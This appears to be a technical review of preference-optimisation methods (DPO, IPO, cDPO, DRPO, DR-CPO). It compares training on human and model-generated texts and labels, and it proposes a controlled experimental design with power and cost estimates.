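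Every model trained on SHP scored below Zephyr's original 6.75. SHP-trained models also did worse than untrained ones in Banerjee and colleagues' tests. IPO therefore led DPO on SHP only because it lowered Zephyr's score less.

Devanathan and colleagues put more emphasis on another result, that DPO with the full Arena dataset improved on Zephyr when it used GPT-4 Turbo's labels (6.99) but not when it used the visitors' (6.72). They suspected that GPT-4 might favour models trained on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, so three colleagues compared 160 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The three preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels 63 times and the other 46 times, with 51 ties. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

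Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the labels explain the gap. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so the labels no longer held any information about preferences. On the Arena data, DPO still scored 7.08 with GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 6.70 with the visitors', almost the same as before. On UltraFeedback, the swap lowered its score from 7.23 to 6.40. The Arena dataset may be too small for preferences to have had a measurable effect on these questions. If so, we can't learn much from it about whose preferences are better.

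They used such swaps to test *conservative DPO* (cDPO), which assumes that some labels are wrong and so should do better than DPO on noisy data. They compared the two methods at four noise levels on each of four datasets: the two sets of Arena labels, UltraFeedback and SHP. cDPO beat DPO in only one of the 16 comparisons, on SHP with half of the pairs swapped, where there were no preferences left to learn. These results provide no evidence that cDPO works better with human labels than with model labels.

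### Real and model-written rejected texts

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varies the source of the rejected texts while keeping the same task, which is to train a model to write book reviews in the style of a particular Amazon customer. The dataset has each customer's own reviews but no rejected alternatives, so the researchers tried using other customers' real reviews and reviews generated by a language model.

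All five methods in the comparison use DPO's loss and differ in how they choose pairs:

- Plain DPO sets the customer's own review against one alternative.
- CoPE and DICE choose pairs using DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio in its loss.
- Utility gap (UG), the team's own method, looks for pairs in which one text is much more similar to the customer's real review than the other.
- Error-gated utility gap (EG-UG) also gives priority to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

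The scores measure how closely the trained model's reviews match the wording of the real ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and METEOR also counts related words, such as synonyms.

| Method | ROUGE-1, real rejected reviews | ROUGE-1, model-written | METEOR, real rejected reviews | METEOR, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
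| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| UG | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| EG-UG | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

Plain DPO scored higher than CoPE and DICE on ROUGE-1 when the rejected reviews were real, but lower than both when they were written by a model. Training against model-written reviews may teach DPO to avoid sounding like a machine instead of teaching it what is distinctive about each customer.

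DPO stayed ahead of CoPE and DICE by METEOR, but UG and EG-UG fell from the top two places to below DPO and CoPE. Which methods changed places therefore depends on the measure. Jin and colleagues conclude that model-written texts can replace real ones for their own methods. The ROUGE-1 scores support this, but their methods also use ROUGE scores to choose training pairs, so this measure favours them.

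The comparison covers one dataset and has no error bars. Its smaller differences are also somewhat doubtful. For another baseline, which trains a separate set of added parameters for each customer, the paper reports a ROUGE-1 score of 0.339 on this dataset in the main results but 0.365 in this comparison. That gap is about as large as the fall in plain DPO's score.

The ranking of methods can also differ between two datasets of the same kind. In a preliminary test, Jin and colleagues compared five loss functions, including DPO and IPO, on real Amazon reviews of films and of CDs. DPO had the highest ROUGE-1 score on both datasets and IPO the lowest, but the methods in third and fourth place swapped. A similar swap between a human-written and a synthetic dataset may therefore not be due to one of them being synthetic.

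### A doubly robust method for paired data

Xu and colleagues' method, *doubly robust preference optimisation* (DRPO), applies the idea behind DR-CPO to pairs of answers. It estimates how often readers would prefer the policy's answer to one from the reference policy, which produced the answers in the data. A preference model $\hat g(y, y')$ predicts the probability that a reader prefers answer $y$ to $y'$.

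Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the two answers in a pair, and let $Z$ be 1 if the reader preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the prompt, the pair's contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(y, Y_a)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\,(w_1 - w_2)\,\big(Z - \hat g(Y_1, Y_2)\big)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the importance weights of the two answers. The sum on the left is the preference model's prediction of how the policy's new answers would do against the old ones. The term on the right corrects it using the reader's actual choice.

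Suppose the model gives a polite reminder a 70% chance of beating a blunt one, and the reader picks the polite one, so the prediction was 0.3 too low. If the policy writes the polite reminder 1.5 times as often as the reference policy does, and the blunt one half as often, the correction is $\frac{1}{2} \times (1.5 - 0.5) \times 0.3 = 0.15$. If both weights were equal, the correction would be zero, because the policy would not have shifted towards either reminder.

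As with DR-CPO, the bias depends on the product of two errors, in this case those of the preference model and the reference policy. Xu and colleagues also derive upper limits on how far each method's policy can fall short of the best one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the limit for PPO includes the reward model's error, the limit for DPO includes the reference policy's error, and the limit for DRPO includes only the product of the two. If the errors were 0.2 and 0.1, DRPO's term would be 0.02.

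Theory gives a reason to expect the ranking of DPO and PPO to depend on the data. Experimenters who generate all the answers from one model know the reference policy exactly, which should favour DPO. When the answers come from many writers, experimenters have to estimate the reference policy, and PPO may do better if its reward model is accurate. But the theoretical limits contain unknown constants and describe the worst case, so they don't show which method will do better in a particular test.

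DRPO also avoids two possible causes of DR-CPO's trouble on the Hong Kong texts. First, the policy writes the new answers at every update, so a push shared by all of them cancels out on average. Second, any mistake in the prediction for a pair pushes the two old answers in opposite directions, so it doesn't make both more probable. Xu and colleagues also limit the importance weights and keep a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

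They tested the method on three datasets, each for a different purpose.

**Film reviews.** A model fine-tuned on real IMDb reviews received the first five words of a review and wrote two continuations. A sentiment classifier scored both, and the experimenters sampled a preference from the resulting Bradley–Terry probability. They therefore knew the true preference model and the true reference policy, and could replace either with a bad one. The bad preference model gave random numbers, and the bad reference policy was the model before fine-tuning.

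With 3,000 pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model, the typical error in the estimated win probability was 0.02 when the reference policy and the preference model were both correct. It was 0.09 when only the reference policy was wrong, 0.13 when only the preference model was wrong, and 0.21 when both were wrong. This supports the claim of double robustness, although with the wrong preference model the error had almost stopped shrinking after 1,000 pairs. In theory it should keep falling towards zero, but the limit on the weights may have prevented that. The experiment tests only the estimate for a fixed policy, so it doesn't show whether DRPO trains better policies than other methods on simulated labels.

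For the TL;DR summarisation dataset, the preferences came from Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, and the experimenters used a public fine-tuned model with about 1 billion parameters as the reference policy. That model was trained on a filtered part of the data, but the summaries in the pairs came from various models and Reddit users, so the reference policy didn't match the sources of the summaries. DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO. It also beat seven related methods, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%.

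The highest of these win rates was against IPO. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO but ran DPO and its variants with default settings. IPO improved greatly with tuning in Devanathan and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a better-tuned IPO would have lost by much less. The judge, a version of GPT-4o, was also told to favour the shorter summary if it was clear, so the result partly depends on how short each method's summaries are.

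For the HH dialogues, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their own 1.5-billion-parameter reference policy on the preferred and rejected replies. They chose the dataset because earlier work suggested that its labels contain noise that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe. DRPO's lead was smaller on HH and depended on its preference model. With a general preference model, which doesn't assume that each answer has a single score, it did best. With a Bradley–Terry model, it won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was roughly level with DPO. On a separate set of general instructions, DRPO with the general preference model did about as well as the versions of DPO designed for noisy labels.

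DRPO's lead over DPO was smaller on HH than on the other dataset, but DPO did not overtake it. The theory could explain this, because the reference policy for HH was trained on all the replies and was probably closer to the distribution that produced them. But the starting model, its size and the task also changed. The texts in both datasets came largely from language models and the preferences from people, so the smaller lead on HH is not evidence of a difference between human and synthetic data.

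## How can a test be built so that it measures the method?

The ranking of CPO and DR-CPO reversed between Lin and colleagues' datasets, but the source of the texts, the readers' task, the amount of data and the type of outcome model all changed too. A better test would change one of these at a time. The Hong Kong experiment is a good starting point because its texts contain known arguments that experimenters can reword.

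### Crossing the texts with the labels

Banerjee and colleagues compared human data with data in which one language model wrote the texts and another labelled them, so the source of the texts and the source of the labels changed together. A crossed design separates their effects by combining every source of texts with every source of labels.

For Hong Kong, experimenters could draw 1,000 sets of two or three arguments, choosing the number of arguments independently of whether the commitments are among them. They would then express each set in three ways:

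- **Assembled:** the program joins prewritten passages, as in the original experiment.
- **Model-rewritten:** a language model turns the assembled text into continuous prose with the same arguments.
- **Human-written:** a volunteer receives only the list of arguments and writes an appeal.

One original text that Nakamura and Imai reproduce goes straight from Hong Kong's 150 years of separate government to the Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992. A language model might link the two points with a sentence about promises, while a volunteer might begin with the act and add a personal reason for caring about it.

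Four people would rate each text on the original scale from 0 to 100, and a language model would answer the same question four times. This would give six datasets, with 4,000 ratings in each. Experimenters would shift the model's ratings to match the people's average, because the average may itself affect training. They would then train CPO and DR-CPO on each dataset and test all the policies on the same prompts, drawn equally from the three kinds of text.

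The table shows what each explanation of the Hong Kong result predicts.

| Explanation | Outcome model's predictions | DR-CPO compared with CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial wording | Poor on assembled texts, better on human-written ones | Behind only on assembled texts |
| Varied opinions among readers | Poor with people's ratings, good with the model's | Behind only with people's ratings |
| The average rating, or the weights on generated texts | Good in some datasets | Behind even where predictions are good |

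The results could still be ambiguous. Fine-tuning on a small stock of passages probably makes the weights on generated texts more extreme, so a problem with the weights might also appear only on assembled texts. A constant-prediction baseline, described below, can distinguish between the two explanations. The design also uses only one topic, so testing whether the texts' common subject was the problem would require assembled texts on many topics.

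### How well could the outcome model have done?

An outcome model that explains 2% of the variance in ratings may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much readers of the same text disagree. Measuring that disagreement requires several people to read the same text, which hardly ever happened in the original experiment.

Suppose $k$ people read each held-out text, and the experimenters compare the model's predictions with the average rating of each text. The largest share of variance that a model can explain is then

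$$\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(g) + \sigma^2/k}$$

If the texts' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points and different readers' ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 28, a model can explain at most 3% of the variance in individual ratings but 39% of the variance in averages over 20 readers. A model that explains 20% of the variance in those averages has therefore captured about half of the variance that can be explained. With 200 such texts, experimenters can estimate $\text{Var}(g)$, which is 25 in this example, with a standard error of about 6.

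Held-out texts from the same source are still not enough, because the outcome model also has to score other texts during training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed how much such a check can miss. They labelled pairs of answers by combining UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, giving instruction-following three times as much weight. They trained reward models on four sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly an advantage in one quality correlated with an advantage in the other. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

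| Correlation in training | New pairs of the same kind | Pairs with a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by less than two points on familiar pairs and by almost seven on the others, so testing only on familiar pairs would have revealed little of the problem.

For DR-CPO, people should therefore also rate texts by the finished policy and texts by the original Llama 2, which the outcome model scores during training. With 400 texts from each source and one reader per text, the average rating for each source would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, precise enough to reveal an outcome model that overrates the policy's texts by 5 points.

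### Replacing the outcome model

Experimenters can find out what the outcome model contributes by putting simpler models in its place and leaving the rest of DR-CPO unchanged.

**A constant prediction** gives every text the average rating. If DR-CPO with this constant trails CPO by as much as ordinary DR-CPO does, the regression's errors on particular texts are not the main cause of the gap. Experimenters should also run CPO on centred ratings, which subtracts the same constant without using any generated texts. If centred CPO does better than DR-CPO with a constant, the generated texts or their weights are making the results worse.

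**A shuffled model** is the same regression, trained on ratings that have been randomly reassigned to other texts. Its predictions vary from text to text only because of noise. With 100 word categories and the 2,072 ratings from the second round alone, those predictions would typically differ from the average by about 6 points. If the shuffled model does worse than the constant, noisy predictions are harmful. If the real model does no better than the shuffled one, it has learned nothing useful about readers.

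**Known attributes** are the seven indicators that show which arguments a text contains. If a regression on these indicators beats the constant and one on word categories doesn't, the texts contained useful information that the word categories missed. If neither beats the constant, there was probably too little to learn from this many ratings. This baseline takes more work than the others because someone has to mark the arguments in every generated text. The markers should also check the volunteers' texts, since a person asked to write about the treaty may also mention the protesters' bravery.

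### Adding noise until the ranking changes

Experimenters can control the noise by using a formula instead of a reader to score the texts. They could choose a formula whose scores for the Hong Kong texts have a standard deviation of 5 points, then add random errors with standard deviations of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Everything else should stay the same, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment. They shouldn't cut scores off at 0 and 100, because that would change the average as well as the noise.

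At each level, they would compare DR-CPO with its constant-prediction version. The approximation used earlier for a regression's error predicts where the outcome model should stop helping. With $k$ word categories, $n$ ratings and a standard deviation of $s$ between the texts' true averages, the regression is more accurate than a constant only if

$$\sigma < s\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}$$

For 2,072 ratings, the limit is about 23 points with 100 categories and 32 points with 50. If the ranking changes near the predicted level, and halving the number of categories moves that level as predicted, that is good evidence that prediction errors cause the change. If DR-CPO already trails CPO when there is no noise, something other than prediction errors is the cause.

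Experimenters can also make the task harder by weakening the signal. In the simulations by Wood-Doughty and colleagues, one setting controlled how much the ranking of words in a vocabulary differed between two groups of texts, and another controlled how strongly each group followed its ranking. With the ranking setting at 0.52, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.7 increased a classifier's accuracy from 60% to 97% to 100% on the simplest texts. Because equal changes in a setting can change the difficulty by very different amounts, it's better to space the tests by measured accuracy.

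A separate series could represent readers with different tastes by giving a growing share of the simulated readers another formula, such as one that penalises the commitment argument.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose one method's true win rate is 52%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, experimenters need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.52 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

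comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The number needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 53% | About 2,200 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 51% | About 19,600 |

A method with a true win rate of 52% has only a 43% chance of showing a significant lead in the 2,000 comparisons that Lin and colleagues made per dataset, and a 16% chance in the 600 they made in the experiment with reversed ratings.

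Showing that a win rate differs between two datasets takes more comparisons, because both estimates contain error. To detect a two-point difference with the same reliability, experimenters need about 9,800 comparisons on each dataset.

These numbers leave out random variation between training runs. This variation affects every comparison between the same two trained policies, so adding prompts can't average it out. Suppose win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of two points. With one run per method and 4,900 comparisons, the standard error is 2.1 points. Spreading the same 4,900 comparisons over ten runs per method reduces it to 0.95. The near-tie between Lin and colleagues' two CPO policies is weak evidence of the usual variation, because it comes from a single pair of runs.

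### Judges and people

The judge shouldn't come from the same family as the model that labelled the data. In the crossed design, experimenters can check for favouritism by using two judges from different families. If a judge prefers DR-CPO only on the datasets that a model from its own family labelled, its preference is suspect.

People also need to check the judge, and the usual check covers too few pairs. Lin and colleagues had people judge 200 pairs, which is enough to estimate roughly how often GPT-4 agrees with people. But a win rate from 200 pairs could be off by seven points in either direction.

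To get more from a limited number of human choices, a test can have the judge decide every pair and people decide a random sample, then correct the judge's win rate by the average difference between their choices in the sample. This estimate has the same form as DR-CPO's, with the judge as the outcome model, and it has the same weakness. GPT-4 agreed with a person on about 61% of pairs. At that rate, the difference between their choices has a variance of 0.39, while people's choices alone have a variance of 0.25, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one based only on the human sample. The method helps only if judge and person agree on more than 75% of pairs. Giving the judge's choices less weight would avoid the loss of precision, but at 61% agreement it would reduce the number of human choices needed by only about 5%.

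An experiment needs nearly 4,900 human choices to detect a 52% to 48% preference for one method's texts. If each person judges 20 pairs, as in Lin and colleagues' study, that takes about 245 people. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, the comparisons would cost about $6,400.

Even then, the judges only choose the more convincing text, whereas the original readers rated their own support for helping the protesters. Each new reader could instead read one text from a trained policy and answer the original question. That would measure the policies' values directly, but detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,100 readers per policy, because readers' ratings vary by 28 points.

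### Changing one thing in a text

A language model that adds the commitments to a text may also make it longer or more formal. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, deals with this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. If the rewriting affected nothing else, the text's score would return to its original level.

Suppose readers give an original text containing the commitments an average of 62 points. The average falls to 57 after a model rewrites the text to remove the commitments, and rises to 60 after the model puts them back. The original scores 5 points higher than the first rewrite, but 2 of those points come from the model's way of writing. The 3-point difference between the two rewrites measures the effect of the commitments, provided the model's style affects both scores equally. For the same reason, the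 model should rewrite every text in the model-rewritten group, including those whose arguments stay the same.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, identify features inside a language model that are associated with a concept, such as civility, and strengthen one of them while the model writes. This lets them vary the concept by degrees. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, features in the middle layers responded much more predictably than those in the early layers (1.71 against 0.44 on their scale), but the texts were slightly less coherent (2.41 against 2.59 out of 3). Readers might react to the awkward writing instead of the concept.

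Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are rarely "surgical", so they adjust for other differences between the texts. To do this, they use a numerical representation of the texts from which they have removed the target concept. In their simulations, this worked clearly better than adjusting with the full representation, but it can only account for differences that the representation captures.

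People can make the changes instead. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, asked survey participants to write arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration. Other participants then edited each argument to show more or less intellectual humility (readiness to admit that one may be wrong) while keeping the rest the same. Readers gave 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts. Human editors can also change more than they intend, but anyone can check by comparing the two versions.

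Tierney and colleagues also used these texts to test existing methods for estimating the effect of wording. They selected texts so that humility and respectfulness tended to occur together, and adjusted the ratings so that respectfulness affected them and humility had a known effect. TextCause, which had been accurate on Pryzant and colleagues' simulated clicks, consistently estimated humility's effect as about zero. Weighting the texts with a model based on word counts gave estimates much closer to the true effect.

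### Collecting data for the test

TextCause failed on other researchers' data, which supports the blind competition that Keith and colleagues proposed. For preference optimisation, the organisers could build the six Hong Kong datasets with several noise levels and give competitors only the texts and ratings. They could also give every team the same tuning budget, since otherwise a well-tuned method may beat a better method that was tuned less.

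Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want researchers to control the texts that people compare instead of collecting whatever users happen to produce. Their own example shows why. To learn how readers weigh truthfulness against instruction-following, a reward model needs pairs in which each answer is better on one of them. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

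$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Two qualities favour different answers in 50% of random pairs if they are uncorrelated, but in only 14% if their correlation is 0.9. In the second case, about 1,400 of 10,000 randomly collected pairs would help separate the effects of the two qualities, whereas experimenters who generate the answers deliberately could make all 10,000 useful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people for short reasons, and choosing pairs about which the reward model is most uncertain. Choosing pairs this way could bias a comparison of methods, because the data for all of them would depend on one method's reward model.

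Their other experiment supports assigning prompts to raters at random. They used the HH dialogues with simulated labels added so that every pair had a label for both helpfulness and harmlessness. When raters with one goal only saw prompts written for that goal, none of three reward models was more than 55% accurate on prompts written for the other. When goals and prompts were unrelated, the three models reached 60% to 64%. However, randomly assigned raters may be poor judges of answers to questions they would never ask.

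To learn how much readers' choice of texts distorts the ratings, experimenters could let only some readers choose. Keith and colleagues point to an education study that randomly divided its participants into two groups. It randomly assigned people in one group to training in mathematics or vocabulary, and let people in the other group choose between them. A similar study could assign Hong Kong texts to half of its readers and let the other half pick from a list of headings. Experimenters could then train each method on the second group's ratings and measure how much the results differ from those for the first.

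### What the full design would cost

Training on 1,000 sets of arguments, each with three kinds of text, requires 12,000 human ratings. Testing on another 200 sets, with 20 readers per text, requires 12,000 more. The total is nearly six times the 4,055 ratings that Fong and Grimmer collected over both rounds of the original experiment. If a rating costs as much as one of Banerjee and colleagues' comparisons, the ratings would cost about $31,000, not including paying volunteers to write 1,200 texts or people to judge the results. Leaving out the model-rewritten texts would cut the number of ratings by a third. Even the full design would cover only short political appeals on one subject.

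Some of the most useful tests need no new data. Experimenters could rerun the comparison of CPO and DR-CPO after centring the existing Hong Kong ratings or replacing the regression with a constant.
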